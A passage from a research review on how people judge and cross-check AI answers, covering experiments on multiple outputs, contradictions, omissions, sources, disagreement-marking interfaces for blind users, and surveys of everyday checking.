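People who read one passage rated the AI highest at every level of accuracy. Reading two passages lowered the rating, but by less as the model became more accurate. Reading three also lowered it, and that drop barely shrank as accuracy rose. Comprehension was better with two passages than with one, and worse with three. The researchers therefore recommend showing one output when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate.

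However, the estimated benefit of a second passage grew as the model became more accurate, and conflict between passages can't explain that. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time gives a conflicting pair only about 4% of the time. At that accuracy, the estimates depend almost entirely on the 54 people who saw only correct passages, 18 for each number of passages, so a few attentive readers in one group could produce the difference.

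The experiment also used only one question, and its passages came from a model that is now more than three years old. Another subject could give different results, especially one on which readers hold strong views or know enough to judge the details. Most importantly, the researchers did not let participants look anything up. The experiment therefore tested whether people reconsider an answer when they see a conflict, but not whether they would check it, and prompting people to check is the main reason to show them a conflict.

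### Repeated questions and sources

Readers can also find a conflict within one answer or across a conversation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not run their own searches.

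Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

The researchers then had participants try the same questions again with more probing prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. People changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. But their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

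Conflicting answers led some people to the truth. One participant had to say whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first said the car came out in 2008, then said 2006. The participant noticed the conflict, asked three more rounds of questions about the individual facts, and reached the right answer.

Checking sources helped more often. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly although ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by checking a source. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

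### How explanations and sources changed reliance

Kim and colleagues followed this with an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

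| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers to these questions seemed more plausible, so the pattern may not hold for other questions.

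Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links that are broken or don't support the answer might have no effect, or might make a wrong answer more convincing.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may arise because people who open sources are more careful in general. Even so, people who opened a source still got the answer wrong most of the time, so users can fail to correct an error even after opening a source.

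The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was wrong, but an explanation with sources did better when Theta was right. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would give better results only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. People might behave differently, though, once they had learned how accurate the model was.

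### Contradictions inside one explanation

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Another said that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

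People accepted 83% of the wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, about 73% of those with no explanation, and 70% of those with a contradictory one. A contradiction therefore seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. In the lungs example, readers only had to compare two percentages to see the contradiction. Some of the people who accepted contradictory answers probably never noticed the problem, like the students in Glenberg's experiments.

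The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others, and those three may have been easier. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

### Contradictions in right and wrong answers

A later experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used similar questions with 604 people but added contradictions to right answers as well as wrong ones. For instance, one correct answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there was completely banned. Each participant saw two answers of each kind: right and consistent, right and contradictory,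 wrong and consistent, and wrong and contradictory.

People accepted 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Whether an answer was right had no reliable effect on whether they accepted it. They accepted 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, probably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Readers who didn't know the facts thus responded to consistency because they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct.

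Chen and colleagues found that consistency also affected how often participants gave the right answer. When there are two options, a contradiction helps readers if it leads them to reject the wrong one and harms them if it leads them to reject the right one. If contradictions put people off right and wrong answers equally, readers benefit only when the answers containing them are wrong more than half the time.

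In ordinary use, most answers that contradict themselves may well be wrong. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of 12 explanations for wrong answers and 0 of 12 for right ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and a quarter of its wrong answers contain a contradiction, most contradictory answers will be wrong as long as fewer than about 3% of its right answers contain one. Twelve explanations are far too few to show whether the rate for right answers is that low. The researchers also got the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why a false answer was correct, which could produce more contradictions than a normal question would.

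The experiment was designed mainly to test how descriptions of AI affect people's beliefs. Before the questions, most participants watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. The videos made no significant difference to overall reliance, and average acceptance was between 74% and 77% in every group. However, people who saw the machine video were especially wary of contradictions, accepting 57% of contradictory answers and 87% of consistent ones. This suggests that a few minutes of explanation can make people more alert to contradictions without making them reject everything, though it wouldn't help them catch a wrong answer that is consistent.

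### Errors planted in step-by-step reasoning

An explanation can also be wrong without contradicting itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people find contradictions, fabrications and omissions. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning.

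The researchers started with examples of reasoning they had checked for errors, then added one error to most of them. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step to conflict with an earlier one. For a fabrication, which they call a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. For an omission, they removed a step that the conclusion depended on and hid the gap. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

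The table shows how often they said yes. The last two columns separate verdicts that matched the scenario's label from verdicts that didn't. The labels record what most annotators thought, because moral questions have no agreed correct answer.

| Reasoning | All readers | Verdict matched the label | Verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added error | 16% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39% | 31% | 48% |
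| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% |
| Fabrication | 66% | 51% | 78% |

The first row gives the false alarm rate. Some readers who reported an error in the other rows would have done so even if there were none. If 16% of readers report an error whatever they read, only about 28% noticed the omissions, compared with 63% for contradictions and 60% for fabrications.

Readers reported more errors of every kind when the verdict didn't match the label, probably because many of them disagreed with the verdict. But false alarms rose by about as much as correct reports. For omissions, the gap between the two was 27 points when the verdict matched the label and 21 when it didn't. Disagreeing with a conclusion apparently made people more willing to call the reasoning faulty without making them much better at recognizing faulty reasoning.

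Readers who missed an error rated their trust in the AI at 3.1 out of 7 on average, almost the same as the 3.2 given by readers who saw sound reasoning. Those who reported the error gave an average of 2.0. Confident wording made errors slightly harder to find. When the text used phrases such as "without doubt", 41% of readers reported an error, compared with 47% when the wording was neutral. Readers trusted the AI equally with either wording.

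These rates are probably higher than they would be in daily use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error. Readers could also compare the text with the picture. Blind users can't check an image description that way, so we can learn little about them from the 66% rate for fabrications.

### Why omissions are harder to find

AI models also tended to miss omissions more often than other errors. Park and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the same errors. Each model found 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the fabrications and 30–68% of the omissions.

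The difference comes from how much of the error is visible on the page. A contradiction appears as two clashing statements, and a fabrication as one false statement that the reader can compare with the picture. An omission leaves nothing to examine, so the reader has to work out what a complete argument would contain and notice that a step is missing. Readers may also fill in the missing step without realizing it, because people often leave out what seems obvious in conversation. Some readers may have noticed a gap and decided that it didn't matter, in which case 39% is slightly too low as a measure of what they noticed.

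Asking a model to check again helped little. In a repeated test, a model checked each piece of reasoning five times. It caught contradictions every time and fabrications 96% of the time, but omissions only 28% of the time. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts. A user who asked that model five times whether anything was missing would usually have been wrongly reassured all five times.

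Changing the question helped much more. The share of omissions found rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised the share to 90%, but also led to false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. Users can apply the same idea by asking a second model what a medicine label normally includes and whether the description covers all of it, instead of asking whether the description is correct.

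The omissions in this experiment were missing steps in an argument, which a careful reader can sometimes find from the text alone. People would probably find a missing fact, such as a drowsiness warning, even less often. But nobody in the experiment saw a second version of the reasoning, which might have included the missing step. None of these experiments tested whether people notice when one version includes something that another leaves out.

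### Whether to show readers the conflicts

The argument for showing conflicts is that they are one of the few warnings readers respond to, and people rarely question an AI without them. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 57 people who disagreed with a single passage or a consistent set of passages ended up accepting its answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction changed what people accepted, but the correctness of the answer had no reliable effect.

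The argument against showing several outputs is that readers then trust the AI less in general, even when it is right. As with second opinions on AI advice, this matters more as models improve. Lee and colleagues warn that showing three outputs could lead people to underuse a very capable model. But a better model produces fewer conflicting outputs, so the problem arises less often.

A model's average accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to show users one output or several. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong half the time on the kind of question a particular user asks, and a conflict between outputs is one of the few signs of this the user will get. Following the recommendation to show a single output when the model's accuracy is above 90% would remove that sign.

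A conflict between outputs is much more useful when the reader can check which answer is right. In the earlier example of two outputs with overlapping errors, each was wrong 10% of the time and they conflicted on 10% of questions. A reader who checked those questions and settled every conflict correctly would reduce the error rate to 3.6%. Without a way to check, the reader has to guess between the answers or give up on both. Most of these experiments, like those on advice, gave people no way to check, so they measured the harm from conflicts more fully than the benefit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the related point that such research establishes the effects of single cues under controlled conditions, whereas people in real conversations meet many cues at once.

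Lower trust may also do less harm than it seems. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for a language model's claims about scholarly papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with a basic version, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The study could have missed a moderate change, because it was small and some participants had little time to edit the answers. Still, a drop in ratings like the one Lee and colleagues found doesn't by itself mean that people will reject good answers. Lee and colleagues' switching figures are better evidence of that risk, because they record what people did.

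## Tests of interfaces that line up outputs and mark disagreements

Readers in the text experiments had to find conflicts themselves. Software can do this by splitting the outputs into individual claims, matching claims that cover the same point, and marking those that conflict. This should make conflicts much easier to notice, but it can't help with errors that all the outputs share, because they produce no conflict.

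Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea with blind and low-vision users. They also distinguished fabrication, misreading and omission in image descriptions.

### How the software merges nine descriptions

Their prototype sends a picture and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then combines the nine descriptions:

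1. It splits each description into single facts that make sense on their own, such as "a short-hair cat".
2. It groups facts about the same thing. A red shirt and a crimson top count as one fact in different words.
3. Where facts disagree, it joins them with "or", as in "the shirt is red or orange".
4. It notes how many runs of each model support each version, and arranges everything from general points to details.
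5. It condenses this merged description into a summary with three headings: agreements, disagreements and unique mentions.

Users can choose how the software shows the support for each version. In one example, a coffee table has a marble top in five descriptions, a glass top in three and a wooden top in one. The software can show this support as percentages (56%, 33% and 11%), as phrases such as "poorly supported", or as counts for each model. It can also leave the support out.

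The percentages treat the nine descriptions as nine independent votes, but repeated runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so three matching Claude runs are little more evidence than one. The counts by model are more informative here. They show that all three GPT runs and two of the three Gemini runs gave marble, while all three Claude runs gave glass, which is closer to a split of two models against one. Five participants liked the counts by model best, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator and two chose phrases.

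### Fifteen users and nine difficult images

Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 people who already used AI image descriptions. They chose nine images whose descriptions were likely to vary. Three were hard for the models, such as a map covered in numbers, three were poor photos, and three came with a question of taste, such as whether a shirt and pants match. Six of the nine images came from VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people, and the other three came from Reddit.

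Participants saw three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged description and summary, for a total of 45 trials per display. In each trial, they had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable (false, speculative or a matter of opinion), and then rated how reliable the description was.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
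|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Correct flags on factual claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |

A flag is correct if the researchers looked at the picture and judged the flagged claim to be false or impossible to confirm from it. The last three rows leave out flags on opinions and a few irrelevant comments.

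People flagged significantly more claims with either the list or the merged version than with a single description. The difference between the list and the merged version was not significant. The merged version may have led to fewer false alarms, but the gap between 80% and 88% could be due to chance.

The share of correct flags didn't fall when people saw more descriptions. In the experiments with text, by contrast, conflicts made readers doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. The task explains much of this difference. If one description has a bed as the main piece of furniture and another has a couch, at least one is wrong, so anyone who flags the furniture is right. Participants didn't have to decide which version to believe, so the high share of correct flags shows that they noticed conflicts, but not that they could resolve them.

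The fall in perceived reliability was probably at least partly justified. Before the test, the same people had rated AI descriptions in general at only 4.56, but they rated single descriptions of these unusually difficult images at 5.78, which suggests that one fluent description made them too trusting. The study had no easy images, so it couldn't show whether ratings would stay high when nine accurate descriptions differ only in their details.

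### Whether the gain is really fivefold

In the paper's headline result, people flagged 4.9 times as many claims as unreliable with the merged display as with a single description. That figure includes false alarms and flags on opinions. The ratio is similar for correct flags on factual claims alone, at 5.1 (91 to 18).

The bigger problem is that nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Participants correctly flagged 0.4 false or speculative claims per image with a single description and 2.02 with the merged display, about five times as many. But if a single description contains two such claims on average, and the nine together contain ten different ones, participants would have caught about 20% in both cases.

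Chen and colleagues report how many claims people flagged but not how many errors each display contained, so the share of errors that people flagged can't be calculated. The false alarm rate can't be calculated either. False alarms rose from 5 to 13 with the merged display, but that display also contained more true claims that people could wrongly flag.

A user who read only one description would also never have seen some of the extra errors, so catching them would not benefit that user. A fairer test would give all participants the same main description, with known errors, and show half the participants the other eight descriptions as well. The researchers could then compare how many errors in the main description each group caught.

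The single description did give people little basis for spotting errors. They made only 24 flags in 45 trials, so they flagged nothing in at least 21 trials, even though the images were chosen to be difficult. Comparing descriptions therefore probably does help, but the study can't show how much.

It would probably be smaller for ordinary images, which give models less to disagree about. The type of image made a large difference even within the study:

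| Correct flags on factual claims | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that were hard for the models | 4 | 18 | 29 |
| Poor photos | 11 | 39 | 49 |
| Questions of taste | 3 | 12 | 13 |

Poor photos led to the most correct flags with every display. These results show that a bad photo can make models disagree, which gives the user a reason to retake it. A bad photo can also cause several models to make the same error, but the results don't show how often all nine descriptions misread a photo in the same way.

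On questions of taste, people also flagged 11 opinions with each of the larger displays, compared with one with a single description. Disagreement on these questions doesn't necessarily mean that any description is wrong, and several participants valued seeing a range of views, as they might when asking more than one friend about an outfit.

### How comparison displaced other kinds of checking

Participants with a single description had to judge it by other signs. They made 13 of their 24 flags because the description lacked detail, 5 because of hesitant wording and 4 because of past experience with AI. Two people, for example, distrusted the numbers on the map because they knew models often get numbers wrong.

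When people had several descriptions, about 95% of their flags came from noticing differences between them (97 of 101 with the list and 112 of 118 with the merged display). Other signs prompted only 10 flags in 90 trials, compared with 24 in 45 trials when people had a single description. The multiple descriptions still contained vague and hesitant passages, but people rarely flagged them.

This may be partly because time was short and differences were easy to point to. It could also mean that people who compare descriptions stop asking other questions, including ones that might reveal something all the descriptions leave out. Two participants knew what a complete description should contain and noticed omissions without a second one to compare. One saw that the description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients, and the other wondered why the description of a graph didn't mention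 the x-axis.

The absence of hedging can also mislead users. One participant considered the description of a chart about alcohol in Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps". That chart was among the images with the most factual errors.

### What people made of unique mentions and agreement

One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania as unreliable because only some descriptions of the map mentioned the country. The map showed how many Americans have ancestors from each European country, and the models were asked to describe ten of its numbers. If the map had 40 countries and each description covered ten chosen at random, about three-quarters of the descriptions would leave out any given country. Romania's absence from some descriptions was therefore almost no evidence against the claim.

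A claim's absence from other descriptions is a warning sign only if they would normally include it. The software can't easily determine whether they would, and it puts trivial and important claims under the same heading. Another participant needed to know a graph's axes, but only one description mentioned them, and he wasn't sure whether he could trust that information.

Unique mentions can also be the most useful part of the display. The same participant learned from one model that the subject of a photo was out of focus, which mattered because he often posts pictures online. He said he would probably have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT.

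Some participants felt safe about points on which all the models agreed, and one said she felt "pretty secure" about them. But if the models all made the same error, the summary would list it under agreements, where users are least likely to question it.

Some participants used the agreements and disagreements to decide what to examine. For the Taylor Swift chart, one learned that the models agreed on which album had the most references to alcohol but disagreed about the counts, so she read the counts more carefully. Another noticed that models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said he could settle this by holding the bottle and would then trust the mistaken model less. However, a mistake about a bottle's shape is weak evidence of how well a model reads small print.

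### Mistakes in the summary itself

A model writes the summary and can omit a real disagreement or report a false one. The prompt includes instructions to highlight disagreements but leave minor variants out of the agreements section, for example by writing "the shirt is blue" without adding "possibly cyan". The result therefore depends on how the model classifies a difference. Leaving out a shade of blue is harmless, but if eight descriptions gave a tablet's strength as 6 mg and one gave 8 mg, the model might treat the 8 mg as a minor variant and list 6 mg as agreed.

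An interface can mark a disagreement where outputs differ only in wording. One merged description lists "a small side table" and "a nightstand" as alternatives, although both terms could describe the same piece of furniture.

Even the sample summary in the paper has problems. It lists the room's traditional atmosphere as an agreement, then lists a traditional or vintage style as something only Claude noted. Under disagreements, it lists Claude as mentioning a bed and Gemini as mentioning an armchair or couch. GPT also mentioned an armchair, but the summary puts it only under unique mentions, because of its patterned fabric. A user who reads only the disagreements would see a one-to-one split, when two of the three models had mentioned an armchair.

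Chen and colleagues report no test of how often the summaries were accurate. Users can check a summary against the nine original descriptions, but then they have to do the reading it was meant to save. In *Co-audit*, a Microsoft Research paper on tools for checking AI output, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) advise against relying on a language model alone to check itself. They cite a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It wrongly answered that they were, and a judge later fined him.

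### Showing how many samples support each claim

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) keeps one main text answer and tests it against repeated samples from the same model. A language model breaks the main answer into single claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" Other software then looks for the answer in each additional sample and groups answers with the same meaning.

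Small bars appear above key words in the main answer. Blue stands for samples that support the claim, orange for samples that contradict it, and empty space for samples that don't mention it. Clicking a bar shows the alternative answers and the sentences they came from.

This display distinguishes claims that other samples contradict from claims that they leave out. The participant who flagged Romania had confused the two. In the study's test with ten people, users still disagreed about what an omission meant. One would remove any claim missing from most samples, while another would accept a minor detail that no sample contradicted.

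Unlike the merged image descriptions, RELIC checks only the claims in the main answer, so it misses facts that appear only in the other samples. If the main answer left out a drowsiness warning that all the others included, the bars wouldn't show the omission.

The ten participants used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo. One participant accepted 1936 as his year of birth because more than half of the samples gave it, while the other samples gave years from 1920 to 1933. The samples also named different birthplaces in Massachusetts, so some participants changed the text to say only that he was born in that state. Keeping only what the alternatives have in common is a sensible way to handle such a conflict.

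The same method was riskier for another claim. According to the biography, Featherstone entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2007, but the samples gave different years. One participant changed "2007" to "2000s" because all the years were after 2000. The disagreement might also have been a sign that the model had made up the event, and a vaguer date would hide that sign.

Participants gave RELIC an average of 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but rated their confidence in using it only 4.6. All of them used RELIC, and the researchers didn't score the corrected biographies, so the study can't show whether RELIC helped people catch more errors.

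Cheng and colleagues separately measured how well the support for a claim predicted whether it was true. They used biographies from two models, with 20 extra samples for each.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for true claims | 56% | 63% |
| Average support for false claims | 16% | 28% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Support was a useful signal, but many true claims had little of it, so a user who rejected every poorly supported claim would throw out a lot of correct information. The signal was also weaker for ChatGPT, whose false claims turned up in more of its samples.

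The researchers then inspected the claims that were labeled false but had the most support. Of these, 80 of 171 from InstructGPT and 92 of 129 from ChatGPT were actually true. Because of these labeling mistakes, the true AUROC was probably somewhat higher than the measured one. The real errors included wrong numbers and outdated facts, and 40 of InstructGPT's 91 real errors described the wrong person. In one case, the model repeatedly placed a man from Ripley, Tennessee, in the better-known city of Nashville.

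### Comparing an answer with papers or data

Another sample from the same model is a weak check, and three of RELIC's ten users asked for evidence from outside sources. *PaperTrail* provides this for questions about research papers. It splits both the AI's answer and the papers into claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and relevant claims from the papers that the answer leaves out. So it can reveal an omission that every AI answer shares, if the papers contain the missing fact.

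Among 26 researchers at NASA, trust fell from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary source links to 3.68 with *PaperTrail*. The study measured reliance by how much of an AI-written draft participants left unchanged, where 1 means they changed nothing. Reliance was 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with *PaperTrail*, and the difference was not significant.

That measure can't separate good reliance from bad. Someone who checks a sentence and keeps it because it is right gets the same score as someone who keeps it without checking. One participant made no edits but asked questions to verify the answers. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote that it made them depend on the AI more.

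*PaperTrail* tests how well its software finds claims, a step that Chen and colleagues' prototype also depends on. The software found 88% of the claims that people had marked in one collection of texts, and 62% of the claims that a language model had listed in another. If the software misses a claim, the interface can't show it as supported, unsupported or omitted.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how people combine AI checks with their own. Twenty-two people read an article about films and checked its claims against a table of 1,724 films. They had two AI tools, one that gave a verdict automatically and one that answered questions in a chat. They could also explore the table or build charts themselves.

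People became more confident when the tools agreed and less confident when the numbers differed. Ten of the 22 participants treated agreement among several tools as a reason to stop checking. One was "mostly sure" if both AI tools gave the same answer, and completely sure if his own chart also matched. He was right to give the chart more weight, because it came straight from the data. Both AI tools used GPT-4.1, so their agreement was close to getting the same model's answer twice.

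The researchers had planted six claims in the article: three true, two misleading and one that the data couldn't settle. Participants gave 79 verdicts that could be compared with the automatic tool's verdicts on these claims.

| Type of claim | Automatic tool correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Data can't settle it | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

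People missed almost half of the misleading claims. Most of these mistakes involved one claim, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on the fact that dramas had the highest average rating. Agreement between independent methods is evidence only for what they both tested. An AI check and a chart can both confirm the dramas' rating, but neither tests whether audiences universally prefer serious storytelling.

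The participants were also very confident, averaging 6.35 out of 7 across all their verdicts. The study had no comparison group without the AI tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped people find the misleading claims or led people to accept them.

### Products that ask several models at once

Several products now offer such comparisons to the public, including Perplexity's Model Council, which at launch combined answers from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. AiNews reported that only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents it as a way to avoid switching between models and comparing their answers by hand.

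Microsoft also has a feature called Model Council, in Researcher, a Copilot agent that searches the web and a user's work files. Researcher can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and can write more than one report on the same question. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Model Council is available only to members of Frontier, the company's early-access program.

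Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* sends programmers' code to models from several companies for review. It sorts the models' comments into agreements, disagreements and unique points, the same three groups that Chen and colleagues used.

People can also set up a council with a prompt. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision Making* (2026) suggests asking for several perspectives, such as a skeptic and a citation checker, and then a synthesizer to combine them. It presents the council as a way to bring out disagreement and question assumptions, and warns that it can't force "the truth" out of a model. If one model plays every role, the answers may differ in emphasis but still share the same mistakes.

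No published test appears to show that users catch more errors with any of these features. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' study, which used older models, difficult pictures and participants who had been told to look for problems. People who use Model Council for research usually want an answer and may read only the combined one, so how prominently a product displays disagreements could matter as much as how many models it uses.

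To test whether marking disagreements helps users catch errors, a company could take questions with known answers and show some users one model's answer and others a combined answer from three models with the disagreements marked. It could then count how many wrong claims each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. A third group should see the combined answer with the disagreements unmarked. Without this group, a better result might only mean that three models together give more accurate answers than one.

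### What comparison costs the reader

A screen reader speaking 300 words a minute would read one 100-word description in 20 seconds and nine in three minutes. Chen and colleagues allowed only four minutes per image, so their participants may have had little time left to think about what they heard.

Screen reader users hear the descriptions one after another, so they also have to remember the earlier ones. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list contained too much information. One called it "way too much because you have to remember all of them."

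Sighted people have similar trouble. Before building RELIC, Cheng and colleagues watched five people compare samples in an ordinary interface. One said they could not compare more than three and would trust the model if the first three agreed. Another complained of having to go back and forth and memorize everything. All ten people who later tested RELIC said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT the same question several times and compare the answers.

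A summary reduces the work of comparing descriptions, and 11 of Chen and colleagues' 15 participants liked it best. The merged description was less popular because some found the number of alternatives overwhelming. But participants flagged nearly as much with the list, which most of them disliked, as with the merged description. The summary's main proven advantage is therefore that people are more willing to read it, which matters in daily life, where they aren't paid to compare descriptions.

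The gain also has to outweigh the added false alarms. Compared with a single description, the merged display led to 73 more correct flags and 8 more false alarms in 45 trials, or about nine to one. The list led to 51 more correct flags and 12 more false alarms, or about four to one. Both ratios come from images chosen to be difficult. If errors were ten times rarer and false alarms just as common, the merged display would add about 7 correct flags and 8 false alarms. Checking each flag, right or wrong, may also take extra time.

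Fewer outputs might provide most of the benefit. Cheng and colleagues found that three extra samples from InstructGPT gave an AUROC above 0.80, while twenty gave 0.86. Chen and colleagues' prototype could show one description from each of its three models, which would cut the reading by two-thirds and keep the differences between models. Chen and colleagues didn't test this smaller set, so it's unknown how many of the 91 correct flags it would preserve.

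Participants didn't want a comparison for every picture. Most of the images they brought to test involved a question with practical risk, such as the dose of a medicine, the path of a tornado or whether a wound was healing. A comparison is worth a few extra minutes when a mistake could cause harm. A shared error would also do the most damage in these cases, so even full agreement on a dose should not replace a call to a pharmacist.

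## Surveys and interviews on everyday cross-checking

In most of the experiments and interface tests, researchers chose the outputs that people compared and often told them to look for problems. In daily life, people decide for themselves whether to check an answer, and they usually see only one. Surveys and interviews record how people say they decide, and a few studies also recorded what they did.

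### How many people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely, and 2% said never. AI users and non-users gave broadly similar answers.

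The researchers also asked whether, why and how people check what AI gives them. People answered in their own words, and 890 of the answers were relevant.

| What people wrote | Number | Share of 890 |
|---|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 669 | 75% |
| They always check | 117 | 13% |
| They check rarely or never | 216 | 24% |
| They compare the answer with other sources | 226 | 25% |
| They check if an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 99 | 11% |

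The 75% figure covers only the people who answered this question. The 669 who check are 45% of the whole sample, which includes many people who don't use generative AI. For some respondents, checking included looking at grammar or tone, or at whether the AI had understood the request. None of these checks would reveal a false claim in a well-written answer.

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because many people gave no method or reason. Someone who wrote only "yes" may well use a search engine.

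Respondents who didn't check gave three main reasons: the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking took too long. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another had checked at first but stopped after using AI for a while. Stopping is reasonable if the answers were right, but users know only about the mistakes they noticed.

### Search engines, people and second AI tools

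People commonly checked AI answers with search engines and websites, and some opened the links provided in the answer. Others asked an expert or someone they knew. Only a few said they compared several AI tools. The survey suggests that checking with a second AI was unusual in 2025, but Kelley and colleagues give no separate counts, so the exact share is unknown.

A web search may also return AI output. Kelley and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that most US adults have seen AI summaries in search results. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against such a summary is comparing two AI outputs, perhaps without realizing it, and both may rely on the same web pages. One respondent looked for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying", but a person who searches for support may find it even for a false claim.

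In another part of the survey, people marked which phrases they liked in sample messages about AI. They liked reminders to double-check and disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes. They especially disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results, although this inconsistency is what makes comparing outputs useful. Some wanted to know how to check, and one asked for ways to do it "quickly and easily".

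### How blind users check in daily life

The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* used several kinds of evidence besides a second app:

- Familiar things: people tried a tool where they already knew the answer, to learn what it could do before relying on it.
- Touch and hearing: an app described a package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob.
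- Sighted people: one person who doubted an app's answer about the color of a shirt would ask the driver on the way to university.
- Other devices: one person read letters from college with a phone app and again with a portable scanner.

Touch and a sighted driver don't share the AI's errors, and a scanner at least makes a new image.

One participant used Be My AI, an image-description app built on GPT-4, to read the extension number of a work phone. The participant then called the number to see if the phone would ring, and reached the school counselor instead. Calling the number is a better test than getting a second description, because two apps could misread the number in the same way, but the phone still wouldn't ring.

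Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI. When in doubt, they most often turned to Google or a website likely to have the answer. One checked a command for the JAWS screen reader on its maker's website. Some asked the same AI again, later or in a new chat, and some tried another AI.

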